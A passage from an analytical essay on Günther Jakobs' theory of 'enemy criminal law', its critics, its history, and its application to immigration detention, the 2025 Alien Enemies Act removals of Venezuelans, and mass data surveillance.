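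Jakobs is more convincing about what Germany actually did. Given how detainees lived before the 2011 judgment, "enemy" was a reasonable description of their position. Under the newer rules, a detainee still has little opportunity to disprove a prediction about how he would behave if released.

### Who applies the label, and when

Critics also ask how anyone can recognise an enemy. In 1985 Jakobs conceded that people would draw the line between citizen and enemy differently, depending on their assumptions. Governments have defined the enemy very broadly. Jorge Videla, who led Argentina's military dictatorship, counted people who used guns and bombs as terrorists, but also those who inspired violence through ideas "contrary to our Western and Christian civilisation".

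Ambos argues that this vagueness creates a procedural dilemma. Suppose the police arrest a man they believe has founded a terrorist cell. A court could try him under the ordinary rules, presuming his innocence, to find out whether he is an enemy. But then it would be applying citizen criminal law to enemies as well, which undermines the case for a separate law. If the authorities instead applied enemy rules from the outset, they would be assuming what they still had to prove.

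Schick replies that the enemy identifies himself through his criminal conduct, never through his religion or mother tongue. In Schick's account, the state judges him after the fact, and he can become a citizen again by credibly assuring it that he will obey the law. Alejandro Aponte, who has studied enemy criminal law in Colombia, calls it naive to think that the enemy is simply whoever behaves like one, because somebody always decides who counts as an enemy. Schick grants that society makes this decision.

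The dilemma is a weaker objection when enemy treatment follows a verdict. A court that orders preventive detention has already tried the offender as a citizen, and it judges how dangerous he is from what he has done. Jakobs could consistently accept the ordinary trial and say that the separate rules begin after it.

The circularity is much more serious earlier in the process. Under the contact ban, the authorities can cut a prisoner off from his lawyer if certain facts support a suspicion that a terrorist group is putting someone in danger. If the suspicion is mistaken, he has lost the person best placed to show it. Ordinary pre-trial custody also rests on suspicion, but the accused can still consult a lawyer and contest the grounds. The ban is circular because it uses a label to justify taking away the means of disputing that label. Ambos' objection succeeds against rules that do this, whether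 or not anyone calls them enemy criminal law.

### From diagnosis to programme

In 2005 Jakobs told one audience that 95 per cent of his theory was description and told another that 98 per cent was. He has complained that people are punishing the messenger for bad news. Ambos does not accept this defence. Calling someone an enemy already evaluates him, he argues, and in 1999 Jakobs went further and asked criminal law scholars to identify the rules of enemy criminal law. Ambos also accuses him of neglecting a scholar's duty to consider how others may use a theory.

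Schick defends the mixture of description and evaluation. A legal norm that gives nobody practical guidance fails as a norm, so legal theorists have to consider the conditions that make norms effective. In Schick's view, they can establish in general terms that such conditions exist, but what those conditions are in a particular country is a political question.

This separation of description from recommendation is reasonable, but Jakobs does not keep to it when he says what the state must do about terrorists. That inconsistency does not make his recommendation wrong. Asholt sets aside Jakobs' intentions and asks what Jakobs' premises would allow.

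The charge of evasiveness can also apply to the critics. Those who object only to the name "enemy criminal law" may end up with more laws of this kind. Kay Nehm, then Germany's chief federal prosecutor, rejected enemy criminal law at a 2005 conference of criminal law teachers. According to Schick, he called for new rules of exactly that kind at the same event.

### A category that grows with fear

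Asholt's main objection is that Jakobs' theory leaves no limit except the mood of the majority. If Jakobs protects private conduct only until it disturbs the public's trust, Asholt argues, then the protection depends on how anxious people are. Jakobs himself writes that no amount of punishment is right for all time, because a society sure of its power can take an offence lightly, while an insecure one takes it more seriously.

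Asholt's example comes from ordinary politics. In December 2007 two youths attacked a pensioner in the Munich underground. Roland Koch, the premier of Hesse, made youth crime the theme of his election campaign. The proposals that followed included disciplinary camps and preventive detention for some offenders aged 18 to 20. Their stated aim was to let every citizen move about at any hour "free of fear". The targets were young repeat offenders, not people trying to overthrow the state. Asholt takes this as a sign that the reasoning of enemy criminal law is spreading into everyday legislation.

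Jakobs does recognise some limits. He says the state may do no more to an enemy than is necessary, and only as a last resort. Schick infers that the state may disable the enemy but not make an example of him, because the enemy is not responsible for what others might do. In 1995 Jakobs also called for the repeal of several offences that punish conduct well before any harm. He maintains that a despotic order held together by draconian punishments is a regime of force, not a legal order.

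Most of these limits depend on what is necessary, and more becomes necessary as the public grows more afraid. If a frightened public will not use the railways until the police have locked up everyone on a list, then locking them up is necessary to restore its confidence. Jakobs can ask whether a milder measure would work as well, but if none would, he has no settled reason to refuse. He clearly rejects torture, but he would need some principle other than effectiveness to explain why.

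Jakobs also does not show that society is in the kind of danger that would justify exceptions. Asholt finds no scientific support for the claim that a society will perish if too many people break its norms. He contrasts this claim with Lord Hoffmann's opinion in a House of Lords case about detaining terrorist suspects without trial. Hoffmann wrote that the real threat to the life of the nation "comes not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

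Critics are right, with one qualification, that Jakobs' theory sets no limit on who can be treated as an enemy. Under the theory, other people's fear is not enough to make someone an enemy. He must have done something to withdraw the assurance that he will obey the law, so a fearful majority cannot consistently use the theory against people chosen at random. But it can keep lowering how much a person must do to count as an enemy, from planting a bomb to joining a group, and then to raising money for a weapon.

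### The missing golden age

Many critics describe enemy criminal law as a relapse into ideas that legal reformers overcame in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Asholt looked for a period before this relapse but could not find one. In the 1970s, during the campaign against the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, parliament made it a crime to found a terrorist association, to publish instructions for crimes or to advocate them. Lawyers defended these laws as special legislation, which they said would endanger the constitution if it spread to other fields.

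Asholt presents the laws for "combating" economic crime, sexual offences and organised crime as a direct progression from the fight against terrorism. The dates don't quite fit this account, because parliament's first law for combating economic crime dates from 29 July 1976, three weeks before the act that created section 129a on terrorist associations. Legislators seem to have been thinking this way about several kinds of offender at once.

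In 1951, during the Korean War, West Germany made founding an association hostile to the constitutional order punishable by up to five years in prison in serious cases. Ten years later the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provision as it applied to political parties. Preventive detention had been introduced earlier, by a 1933 law, but it was not purely a National Socialist idea. Gustav Radbruch, a Social Democratic justice minister, had supported such measures in 1922, and in 1927 he endorsed an Italian draft code that replaced guilt with dangerousness.

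Radbruch's teacher, Franz von Liszt, wanted the state to reform the offenders it could, deter those who needed only a warning, and make the incorrigible harmless. In an 1880 letter, he described the habitual criminal as someone opposed to the legal order on principle, which is nearly how Jakobs words his description of the terrorist.

Asholt traces the idea back to Cesare Beccaria, the eighteenth-century Italian reformer famous for opposing the death penalty. Beccaria wrote that a just punishment may be only as severe as deterring crime requires. The same principle can be reversed to mean that a punishment *must* be that severe. Beccaria himself allowed executions where nothing else would deter, and in times when a nation was losing or regaining its freedom. Asholt therefore calls the mild and the harsh traditions "branches of the same tree". Both justify punishment by its usefulness, and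 neither has a rule for when a useful measure is forbidden.

Much of this history is compatible with Jakobs' theory. He calls citizen and enemy criminal law ideal types, so he does not need to show that the first ever existed alone. Asholt's evidence is a stronger objection to critics who blame everything on the attacks of 2001 or on Jakobs. But it also weakens Jakobs' proposal to move the enemy rules into a separate code, because if concern with dangerousness runs through all of criminal law, the remaining code would still contain it.

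Asholt doubts that a separate code would keep the rules for enemies from spreading. In 1841 Alexis de Tocqueville defended the French army's burning of crops and seizure of unarmed civilians in Algeria, but he dreaded its officers bringing the habits they had acquired there home to France. In June 1848 one of those officers, General Cavaignac, put down an uprising in Paris, with some 1,500 summary executions. This is only an analogy and not evidence about criminal codes. Still, the same police, prosecutors and judges would presumably apply both of Jakobs' laws, and he does not explain how they would keep the habits of one out of the other.

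Asholt would keep prevention but set an absolute limit on it, a standard of justice that applies however effective a measure might be. He finds that standard in the idea of retribution, which holds that nobody may be punished more than he deserves. He warns that critics who set no such limit condemn the symptoms while accepting the cause. They also remain open to Jakobs' taunt that their constitutional state is a "fair-weather" one, which makes exceptions whenever it has to and passes them off as the rule.

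### Keeping the concept as a warning

Schick proposes to keep the concept, but not as a programme for fighting enemies. He borrows Kant's term "regulative idea", an idea that guides inquiry without describing anything in the world. Lawyers would use "enemy criminal law" to mark every rule that conflicts with treating people as citizens. They would then abolish as many of these rules as they could and keep the rest clearly separate as exceptions.

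The label "enemy criminal law" would also correct a false impression of how guilty these people are. When a court gives the founder of a terrorist group a long sentence, the public assumes that he deserves all of it. Schick points out that the state is partly locking up someone who is "in a relative sense" innocent because it thinks he may be dangerous. Calling this punishment makes him look guiltier than he is. With the label, the state would admit that it is detaining him partly as a precaution. The Constitutional Court makes a similar admission, in gentler language, when it speaks of a special sacrifice.

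Used as a warning, the concept avoids most of the objections, because it no longer implies that anyone has forfeited anything. It is also useful for examining measures that officials describe as routine. But it works only if readers take it as a warning. Schick also accepts that some enemy rules may be necessary to preserve the legal order, and he offers no test for identifying them. He would need something like Asholt's absolute limit to do that.

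### How the doctrine travelled

The theory caused a greater stir in Spain and Latin America than in most other places. Ambos attributes this partly to Jakobs' talented foreign pupils, who carried his ideas home. One of them, the Spanish criminal lawyer Manuel Cancio Meliá, published a book on the subject with him in Madrid in 2003. Cancio Meliá both translated and criticised Jakobs, so Spanish readers met the doctrine and the objections together. By 2006 some postgraduate courses in Latin America devoted a whole unit to the theory.

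Ambos adds that German professors have long exported their theories to countries with related legal systems while learning little in return. He blames the exporters' arrogance and poor command of languages, and the importers' excessive deference. He is judging from his own experience of both worlds and does not measure any of this. The explanation would also fit any successful German doctrine, and to account for this one he points to local conditions. Latin American states had used criminal law against ethnic minorities and oppressed groups since colonial times, and the military dictatorships had justified repression as a defence against internal enemies, so Jakobs gave a theory and a respectable name to a practice that was already familiar there.

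Colombia, with its decades of armed conflict, became the test case. Jakobs said in an interview that such a "torn country" was bound to arrive at enemy criminal law. Aponte, writing about the same conflict, argued that a state prevents any real peace when it systematically denies people their rights in order to pacify the country. Colombia's Constitutional Court cited Jakobs' concept when it declared several provisions unconstitutional. Schick counts this in the concept's favour, while Ambos thinks the doctrine remains just as dangerous when others use it.

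## Citizens, foreigners and enemies: whose protection the law withdraws

Jakobs' distinction between citizens and enemies does not depend on nationality, but states generally protect foreigners less than nationals against detention and expulsion. A government that wants to remove people it considers dangerous can therefore do so much more easily if they are foreign.

### Whom the criminal law addresses

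The British philosopher Antony Duff explains ordinary punishment in terms close to Jakobs'. For Duff, a crime is a public wrong, one that concerns the whole political community as well as the victim. A trial calls the defendant to answer to his fellow citizens, and punishment conveys their condemnation. They have the standing to try and condemn him only if they still treat him as one of them. On Duff's view, a state that stopped treating an unreliable offender as a citizen, as Jakobs recommends, would undermine its own right to judge him.

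Duff treats citizens as members of a particular political community, so he has to explain how its criminal law applies to everyone else on its territory. He compares foreign visitors to guests, who must follow the rules of the house and can expect their hosts to protect them. The comparison fits a tourist better than a woman who arrived at the age of two and never applied for a passport, or a man the state has ordered to leave.

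Lucia Zedner, the criminologist who described the "pre-crime" society, asked in a 2013 essay whether the criminal law is only for citizens. Suppose a court convicts a foreigner of theft because the law binds him too, and the immigration authorities then expel him because he never belonged. The state has held him to a citizen's duties but denied him a citizen's right to stay.

Jakobs gives foreigners full standing from the start but lets them lose it through their conduct. In Duff's account, citizens cannot lose their standing, but foreigners may never have had it. Both problems disappear if the law protects people because they are subject to the state's force, whether or not they belong to that state. Zedner (2010) takes roughly this position in *Security, the State, and the Citizen*, where she calls for due process as a security right that every individual holds against the state.

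### What a foreign passport changes

Zedner describes how British governments in the 2000s began to treat citizenship as something migrants had to earn. A 2009 act introduced "probationary citizenship", under which people might wait up to eight years for full status. Applicants would have had to show a clean record, support themselves and know English, and voluntary work would have shortened the wait. The next government dropped the scheme before it took effect. Its requirements resembled the assurance Jakobs expects of everyone, except that migrants would have had to document theirs. Yet police chiefs had found that migrant communities offended at about the same rate as everybody else.

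Nationality also affects who can be locked up without a trial. Unlike German pre-trial custody, immigration detention requires neither a criminal charge nor suspicion of a crime, because its official purpose is to make sure that someone can be deported. In February 2026, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled that the government may hold noncitizens arrested inside the United States without letting them argue for release in immigration court (Bloomberg Government, *Fifth Circuit Sides With Trump on Immigrant Detention Law*, 2026). By July the same court had set a 90-day limit on due-process grounds, according to Cushing's *Fifth Circuit Says Gov't Can Violate Migrants' Due Process Rights* (2026).

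Deportation can also come on top of a sentence. If a British man and a Jamaican man commit a burglary together in Britain and receive the same prison term, only the Jamaican man can then be deported, and he may lose his home for good. Courts mostly do not regard this as a second punishment. In *Üner v. the Netherlands* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights treated expulsion after a conviction as preventive. Unlike in the later *M. v. Germany*, it did not look past that label, although expulsion may well hurt a long-term resident more than another year in prison.

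A government can also take away a national's citizenship and then treat them as a foreigner. Until 2006, British ministers could do this only for acts "seriously prejudicial" to the country's vital interests. Zedner notes that parliament then lowered the test to whether the loss would be "conducive to the public good". In 2019 the government used this power against Shamima Begum, a Londoner who had travelled to Syria at 15 to join Islamic State. It argued that she would not become stateless because she was a Bangladeshi citizen through her parents, though Bangladesh said it would not let her in. Germany passed a narrower law that year, under which Germans who fight for a terrorist organisation abroad lose their citizenship only if they have another.

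Of all these measures, loss of citizenship comes closest to Jakobs' theory, because it responds to an apparent break with the legal order. But if two people join the same group and do the same things there, the one with a foreign parent may lose citizenship while the other keeps it. Nothing in Jakobs' theory justifies that difference. Loss of citizenship also ends many of a person's duties to the state, whereas Jakobs' enemy keeps his duties.

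### Crimmigration and enemy penology

The American lawyer Juliet Stumpf coined the word "crimmigration" for the merger of criminal and immigration law. Governments punish breaches of immigration rules as crimes and use deportation to deal with crime. A 2019 review, *Penal power and border control*, compares her thesis with Krasmann's critique of Jakobs and with a third approach, in which officials manage whole groups according to risk. It also finds the literature on pre-crime increasingly relevant to borders.

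Stumpf's thesis explains most of these practices better than Jakobs' does. A student who overstays her visa may face detention and removal although nobody thinks she is dangerous. The state is enforcing a rule about who may live in the country, and it would still enforce that rule if she could guarantee that she would obey every other law. Jakobs' concept becomes useful when officials call someone dangerous and use his immigration status to avoid proving it. They then get the same result as in a criminal case, or a harsher one, without a trial.

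Zedner also claims that methods first used on foreigners spread to "irregular citizens", nationals whom the authorities regard as outside civil society. Mary Bosworth similarly argues in *Border Control and the Limits of the Sovereign State* that harsh rhetoric about foreigners endangers freedoms that British citizens have long valued. Both are interpreting the direction of British policy rather than measuring it, but they identify a way exceptional treatment could reach the general population. Their argument resembles Tocqueville's fear about officers returning from Algeria.

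### Enemy combatants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States detained suspected members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban as "enemy combatants". The idea comes from the law of war, under which an army may hold captured soldiers until the fighting ends. An ordinary prisoner of war has done nothing wrong by fighting, and his captors must grant him protected status. The American government denied its detainees that status and held many for years without charge.

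The state confines both the enemy combatant and Jakobs' enemy for the danger they pose, and membership of an organisation is the main evidence of that danger. But Jakobs' enemy is an offender who has turned against a legal order that binds him. An Afghan farmer's son who joined the Taliban never lived under American law and can hardly have withdrawn his loyalty to it. Detention should also end at different points. A combatant goes home when the war ends, while Jakobs' enemy could become a citizen again by giving credible assurance that he will obey the law. Neither condition helps a detainee much in a war against terrorism with no obvious end.

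In principle the American category covered citizens too. Yaser Hamdi, who was born in Louisiana, was captured in Afghanistan and taken to the American base at Guantánamo Bay. Once officials realised that he was a citizen, they moved him to a military prison in the United States. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the government could detain a citizen as an enemy combatant, but had to tell him the factual basis for the label and give him a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker. The government released him to Saudi Arabia that autumn, on condition that he give up his American citizenship.

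The special military courts that President George W. Bush set up in 2001 could try only noncitizens, although the concept of the enemy behind them did not depend on nationality. The ruling in Hamdi's case also partly resolves the dilemma Ambos described, because it requires a hearing on whether someone is an enemy before the state can rely on the label.

### The Alien Enemies Act and Tren de Aragua

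The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 uses "enemy" in an older sense, closer to Schmitt's stranger than to Jakobs' offender. During a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion" by a foreign nation or government, the president may detain and remove that nation's citizens, whether or not they have done anything. The government applied the act to Germans, Italians and Japanese in the Second World War.

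On 14 March 2025 President Donald Trump invoked the act against members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that began in a prison. His proclamation, as the Fifth Circuit describes it in *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2026), declared that the gang was invading the United States, partly at the direction of the Venezuelan government. It covered Venezuelan citizens aged 14 or over who belonged to the gang and were neither naturalised Americans nor lawful permanent residents.

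The proclamation thus combined a test of nationality with a test of dangerousness. Suppose two Venezuelan-born brothers belong to the gang and one has become an American. Prosecutors would have to charge the American and prove a crime, while officers could remove his brother. In Jakobs' theory, both would have the same status. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, objects that earlier presidents had always invoked the act against all citizens of a hostile nation rather than a subset. An official can usually check someone's nationality from a document, but gang membership is much easier to get wrong, so the new use of the act made a hearing more important.

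The Justice Department's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) required officers to tell each person that he had no right to a hearing, an appeal or judicial review. Officers could arrest someone on a "reasonable belief" that he met the criteria and fill in the forms afterwards. Government lawyers could have a person tried for a crime before removal if they thought that would better serve justice, but officers would still remove him once he had served his sentence. Officials could therefore choose, case by case, whether a person was tried first.

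### The points guide

The guidance had a form attached called the "Alien Enemy Validation Guide". Romero and Garcia (2025) reported in *Documents appear to show how Trump admin identifies Venezuelan gang members* that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) submitted the form to the court in late March 2025. An officer first checked the person's age, nationality and immigration status, then added up points for 20 kinds of evidence of gang membership.

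| Category | Evidence and points |
|---|---|
| Court outcomes | Conviction or civil penalty for gang activity (10); court records that name the person as a member and describe specific activity (5) |
| Self-admission | Telling an officer of membership or association, even unwittingly, as in an intercepted call (10) |
| Criminal conduct and information | Crimes committed with members (6); police or intelligence reports of membership (4); credible witness statements (3); detailed media reports (2); doing business with the gang (2) |
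| Documents and communications | Phone calls with known members about gang business (10); messages with known members, or phone data on several members (6); written gang rules or similar papers (6); suspicious financial transactions (3) |
| Symbolism | Gang tattoos (4); insignia or dress (4); social media posts (2); graffiti (2); hand signs (2) |
| Association | Frequently seen with known members (2); group photos with at least two members (2); living with members (2) |

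Officers were supposed to validate anyone with 8 or more points as a member. They could also validate someone with 6 or 7 points after consulting a supervisor and the immigration agency's lawyers. People with 5 points or fewer were to go through ordinary removal proceedings instead, though according to the form a low score "is not a finding" that someone is not an alien enemy. At least one scoring item had to involve conduct or information from the past five years, and a supervisor had to approve every validation.

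A tattoo and a style of dress, at 4 points each, were enough to reach 8. The form instructed officers to consult a supervisor and the lawyers if all the points came from symbolism and association. But a tattoo and a police report naming the man as a member also made 8, and that combination did not require the consultation. The police might have written the report because of the tattoo, and the instructions contain no rule against counting the same fact twice. No item subtracts points, so a steady job or a credible denial could help only if the supervisor chose to consider it. The Justice Department memo does not estimate how often such scores would be wrong.

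On 15 March the government flew 252 Venezuelan men to El Salvador, 137 of them under the act. The Texas Tribune (2025), working with ProPublica and Venezuelan journalists, obtained government data on 238 men sent there. This group also included people removed under ordinary immigration law. Officials knew that only 32 had convictions in the United States. At least 166 had tattoos, but experts told The Texas Tribune that tattoos do not indicate gang membership.

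These figures show that, for most of the men, the label did not rest on an American criminal court's verdict. They do not show how many of the men belonged to the gang, since someone can be a member without a conviction, and the administration said that it had also considered crimes committed abroad. Even a genuine gang tattoo is very weak evidence that someone rejects the law as Jakobs' enemy does.

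### The litigation up to late 2026

The men learned so little that only a few managed to alert their lawyers, who sued at 1:12 a.m. on 15 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), the government published the proclamation that afternoon, an hour before an emergency hearing, and the planes left during the hearing. Chief Judge James Boasberg ordered the government not to give up custody of the men, but officials handed them over in El Salvador, where they spent four months in a prison for terrorists. In July El Salvador released them to Venezuela, which in exchange freed ten Americans and eighty political prisoners.

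On 7 April the Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's orders by five votes to four, because detainees had to bring their challenges individually in the district where they were held. But all nine justices agreed that detainees were entitled to judicial review, and the court required the government to give them notice in time to seek it. On 19 April it barred removals under the act from northern Texas. The law professor Steve Vladeck criticises the first ruling for splitting up the litigation, but credits the court with stopping the removals. By his account, nobody is publicly known to have been removed under the act since 15 March 2025.

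No binding ruling settles whether the proclamation was lawful. In September 2025 a Fifth Circuit panel found that the government's facts did not amount to a war, an invasion or a predatory incursion (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025, *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals*). The full court agreed to rehear the case, which vacated the panel's decision. Meanwhile the government deported the three named detainees under ordinary immigration law, and in August 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed their appeal as moot. Judge James Ho wrote separately that courts should defer to a president who declares an invasion.

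In November 2026 the Justice Department also dropped its appeal against an injunction that protects detainees in the Los Angeles area. According to *DOJ Drops Appeal of Injunction Blocking Alien Enemies Act Deportations* (Laila, 2026), an article from a partisan news site, the department wrote in its motion that it had "elected not to pursue this appeal".

The men sent to El Salvador have won in court but gained less in practice. Boasberg ruled in December 2025 that the government had denied the 137 due process. He then ordered it, in *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2026), to bring back at its own expense any of them who were in third countries and wanted to return, although they would be detained on arrival. The men could also file claims from abroad that the proclamation was unlawful or that they had never belonged to the gang. The government appealed, and two appeal judges disagreed openly at a hearing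 in September, as Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans*.

A separate dispute is over whether officials committed contempt by ignoring Boasberg's orders. An appeals panel told him in April 2026 to end his investigation. The full court reheard the matter on 29 September and seemed sceptical of the government's case, according to the Associated Press in *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). The judges did not say when they would rule.

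For several months, the United States treated 137 people much as Jakobs says a state may treat enemies. Officials used force on them because they were supposedly dangerous and gave them no chance to dispute this. Once the Supreme Court required notice and a hearing, the government stopped using the act and deported people by other means. That suggests officials valued the label mainly because it let them skip the hearing, although injunctions in several districts would have made further removals difficult anyway.

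### Data tools in immigration enforcement

The points guide is a paper form that an officer totals by hand, but several of its items depend on surveillance data, including intercepted calls, phone contacts, payments and social media posts. A program could collect most of this data and add up the points for everyone in a database.

American immigration authorities have been buying and connecting tools that make searches on that scale easier. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about 30 million dollars for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help officials choose whom to arrest and track who had left the country. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible deportation targets on a map and scores the likelihood that each person's listed address is current. Unlike the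 points guide, it does not score whether someone is an enemy, so a wrong address may send officers to the wrong door but does not by itself change anyone's legal status.

The tax authority also agreed in April 2025 to give ICE the addresses of certain people ICE wanted to deport. ICE requested addresses for 1.28 million people and received roughly 47,000 that August. One federal judge had refused to block the agreement in May, but another halted the transfers in November. ICE already had a list of names and used tax records to find the people on it, so the suspicion came before the search. But the records came from people who had filed their taxes as the law requires, and Jakobs would count that kind of conduct as assurance that they obey the law.

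## The case that data surveillance turns whole populations into suspects

American officials applied the Alien Enemies Act to a small group of foreigners. Supporters of extending Jakobs' theory to mass data surveillance argue that such surveillance exposes everyone to a milder version of the same treatment, in which a score can count against people who have had no chance to reply. They often don't explain how a theory about terrorists comes to cover people who have done nothing.

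### Change from within

Krasmann approaches enemy penology through the work of Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied how states govern whole populations as well as individuals. She calls Jakobs' theory a programme, meaning a strategy its supporters offer as the answer to current security problems. It resembles other developments in security policy, "going all the way to Guantánamo".

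In Krasmann's view, such policies transform the constitutional state by stealth, because they look preventive rather than violent. A parliament that repealed the presumption of innocence would face an outcry, but most people would consider it sensible administration to let the police consult one more database to prevent attacks.

Later writers found the same pattern in particular institutions. Boukalas's *U.K. Counterterrorism Law* describes a paradox in which British counterterrorism law follows a logic of enemies that is incompatible with the rule of law, yet the institutions that make and apply it keep their constitutional character. Böhm (2011), in *Der ‚Gefährder‘ und das ‚Gefährdungsrecht‘*, a dissertation that Krasmann supervised, examined Federal Constitutional Court judgments on bugging homes and on preventive detention ordered after sentencing. Böhm concluded that the judges had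 kept the principles of the rule of law but reformulated them, so that criminal law could become more aggressive while still complying with them.

This explains why there is no official announcement that the state now regards its citizens as enemies. But it also makes the thesis hard to refute. If enemy treatment can look exactly like ordinary prevention, a critic can count almost any preventive measure as evidence for the thesis, unless the test is what officials do to people.

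Krasmann also says that these strategies rest on a distinction between a threatening enemy and a population in need of protection, and make that distinction appear unambiguous. González Ruiz (2019), in *El derecho penal del enemigo y la big data*, describes one way this might happen. Companies collect data on what internet users want and fear, then supply them with more of the same. Someone in Mexico who is anxious about crime finds videos by self-appointed experts who predict violence and demand that the state neutralise those responsible. On this account, the trade in personal data creates an audience for enemy criminal law. González Ruiz offers little evidence beyond a YouTube search for the phrase, and he does not argue that surveillance makes everyone a suspect. His argument matters mainly because Jakobs' category of the enemy can grow with public fear, as Asholt objected.

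### Two sentences about big data

Krasmann's account still separates the enemy from the protected population, but Sudhakar and Singh drop the protected population. Their paper is mostly about forensic linguistics, the study of language as legal evidence, which can help a court decide, for example, who wrote a ransom note. The section on enemy penology consists of a quotation from Krasmann and two sentences of their own. They write that racial profiling and automatic techniques, often used in secret, turn enemy penology into a threat to the rule of law, and that big data and large-scale surveillance give it "truly dystopian dimensions, when everyone is a suspect".

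The quotation is about "notorious delinquents" who have forfeited their status as citizens because they are incorrigible. Most people whose data a government searches have no criminal record, so the second sentence does not follow from the quotation alone.

Sudhakar and Singh list the stages of a criminal case, from the complaint to the punishment, and point out that different agencies are responsible for different stages. With a no-fly list, they argue, a computer system takes over the roles of complainant, investigator, prosecutor, jury, judge and executioner. There is no defence lawyer, because the traveller does not know that anyone suspects him. Their account exaggerates the computer's role, since officials nominate people for the American no-fly list, but it does show how someone can suffer the consequences of an accusation he was never told about.

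To get from there to "everyone is a suspect", the argument needs four steps:

1. The state intervenes before anyone has committed an offence.
2. It searches everybody's records instead of starting with a named suspect.
3. It calculates the assurance of good conduct that it used to presume.
4. A bad result costs people treatment they would otherwise have received.

Sudhakar and Singh describe the first step, mention the second and illustrate the fourth with no-fly lists. The third step and the idea that the four belong together are largely reconstructed from Jakobs' theory.

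### Intervening before the act

In her essay for the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, Lucia Zedner gives several British examples of early intervention. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, someone who intends to commit an act of terrorism, or to help another person commit one, is guilty of an offence as soon as he does anything to prepare for it. Buying a map or a railway timetable is enough, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A tourist who buys the same map commits no offence because she lacks that intention. But the purchases look identical, so the police have to look for evidence of intention elsewhere, such as in the buyer's messages, contacts or internet searches.

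The intention itself can be vague. McCulloch and Pickering quote a 2006 Australian ruling that parliament meant to cover an offender who "has not decided precisely what he or she intends to do". *The Right of Asylum and the Return of “Enemy Criminal Law”* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2026) argues that new offences in many Western countries confirm Jakobs' distinction between two kinds of criminal law. It argues that these countries in effect punish people for mere thoughts, while still professing that nobody can be punished for them. This is slightly too strong for the British offence, which still requires an act, however innocent it looks.

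Prosecutors must at least prove these offences in court, but McCulloch and Pickering also use "pre-crime" for substantial coercion based on suspicion alone, without charge, prosecution or conviction. A control order, for example, can restrict where a person goes and whom they meet. In Australia, the authorities could impose control orders on people not suspected of a terrorist offence, and the security intelligence service could detain and question them. The link between coercion and suspicion had therefore already weakened, independently of any automated search.

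Zedner objects that punishing people in advance denies them "the chance to remain innocent". A man who has bought the map may still change his mind. Her objection is strong when the state locks him up, but it hardly applies when a computer only scans his records, because he is still free to do right or wrong. So early intervention does not establish the extension claim by itself. It matters because it creates a demand for information.

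### Searching everyone's records

An official trying to prevent an attack that nobody has yet planned cannot rule people out the way a detective investigating a burglary can disregard anyone who was in another city that night. As McCulloch and Pickering explain, intelligence officers gather vast numbers of facts, many of them meaningless in isolation, in the hope that a pattern will emerge. Much of this information has nothing to do with crime. Security services have long collected it, but McCulloch and Pickering argue that under pre-crime laws it can also lead directly to coercion, such as a control order or preventive detention.

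Singelnstein (2025), a criminologist at Goethe University Frankfurt, describes where this demand leads in *Neue Gesichter sozialer Kontrolle*. He distinguishes four models of social control, his term for the ways a society deals with conduct it regards as a problem. Violence at a railway station can illustrate all four.

In the disciplinary model, a court punishes a man who has stabbed someone at a station so that he and others will internalize the rule against violence. In the prevention model, which is traditional police law, officers remove a man who is threatening another passenger because harm is likely. In the precautionary model, harm need only be possible, so police may watch a man they consider dangerous even if they cannot say when, where or whom he might attack. In the prediction model, software assesses everyone who passes through the station, even when no particular event has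 prompted it.

Singelnstein treats these models as ideal types that exist side by side. Courts still punish people for stabbings, but newer methods have grown up around criminal law and partly within it. He examines four from recent German practice and debate:

- Hamburg created the first zones where people may not carry weapons in 2007, and many cities and railway stations now have them. Breaking the ban leads to a fine, as in the disciplinary model. But Singelnstein thinks the zones mainly produce more police checks of people who have given no grounds for suspicion.
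- Camera systems with image recognition can detect a fight or a fall onto the tracks. They can also pick out people who suddenly start running or who linger where others usually do not.
- Upload filters compare every video or song with a database of copyrighted works before it appears online. Under the European proposals known as chat control, similar software would scan private messages for images of child abuse.
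- Programs for analysing large amounts of data look for risk factors and estimate where crimes will happen or who will commit them.

These methods extend control by letting the authorities act earlier and search more widely. The grounds for acting shift from suspicion and danger to risk, and finally to a person's social profile. Comprehensive and permanent calculation replaces occasional searches.

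German policing has moved less far than this suggests, as Singelnstein's own details show. Most German prediction software forecasts burglaries in particular neighbourhoods, and some states have already abandoned it. Police do assess individuals, and each state classifies some hundreds of people as high-risk, but officers do this by hand, using points for risk factors. Several states have bought Palantir software for automated analysis, which was still confined to the police's own data. Singelnstein expects these two developments to merge, although he says that data protection law still keeps them apart. The second step therefore already fairly describes what banks do with payments and video platforms do with uploads, but it remains partly a forecast for the German police.

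### From presumed to calculated assurance

In Jakobs' theory, most people provide cognitive assurance just by living ordinary lives, and nobody asks them for proof. Anyone who wants to extend his theory to mass surveillance has to show that this is changing.

In *La digitalización de las masas y los riesgos del dataísmo*, Álvarez Antelo and Enríquez Sánchez (2020) come closest to connecting Jakobs' theory with data surveillance. The two, an engineer and a social scientist at the University of Valladolid in Spain, treat cognitive assurance as the theory's key idea. They argue that if people count as reliable only when they behave as expected, a government can classify any act of dissent as destabilising and therefore dangerous. It then identifies enemies by how they appear to others rather than by what they have done. They say crime-prediction software extends this risk from the poor, the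 marginalised and racial minorities to the whole population.

They also quote the Argentine criminal lawyer Eugenio Raúl Zaffaroni, who observes that nobody can foresee exactly what a person will do, not even that person. A judgment that someone is dangerous therefore stays open until the person who made it decides otherwise. This applies well to databases, because no number of harmless payments can prove that the next one will be harmless.

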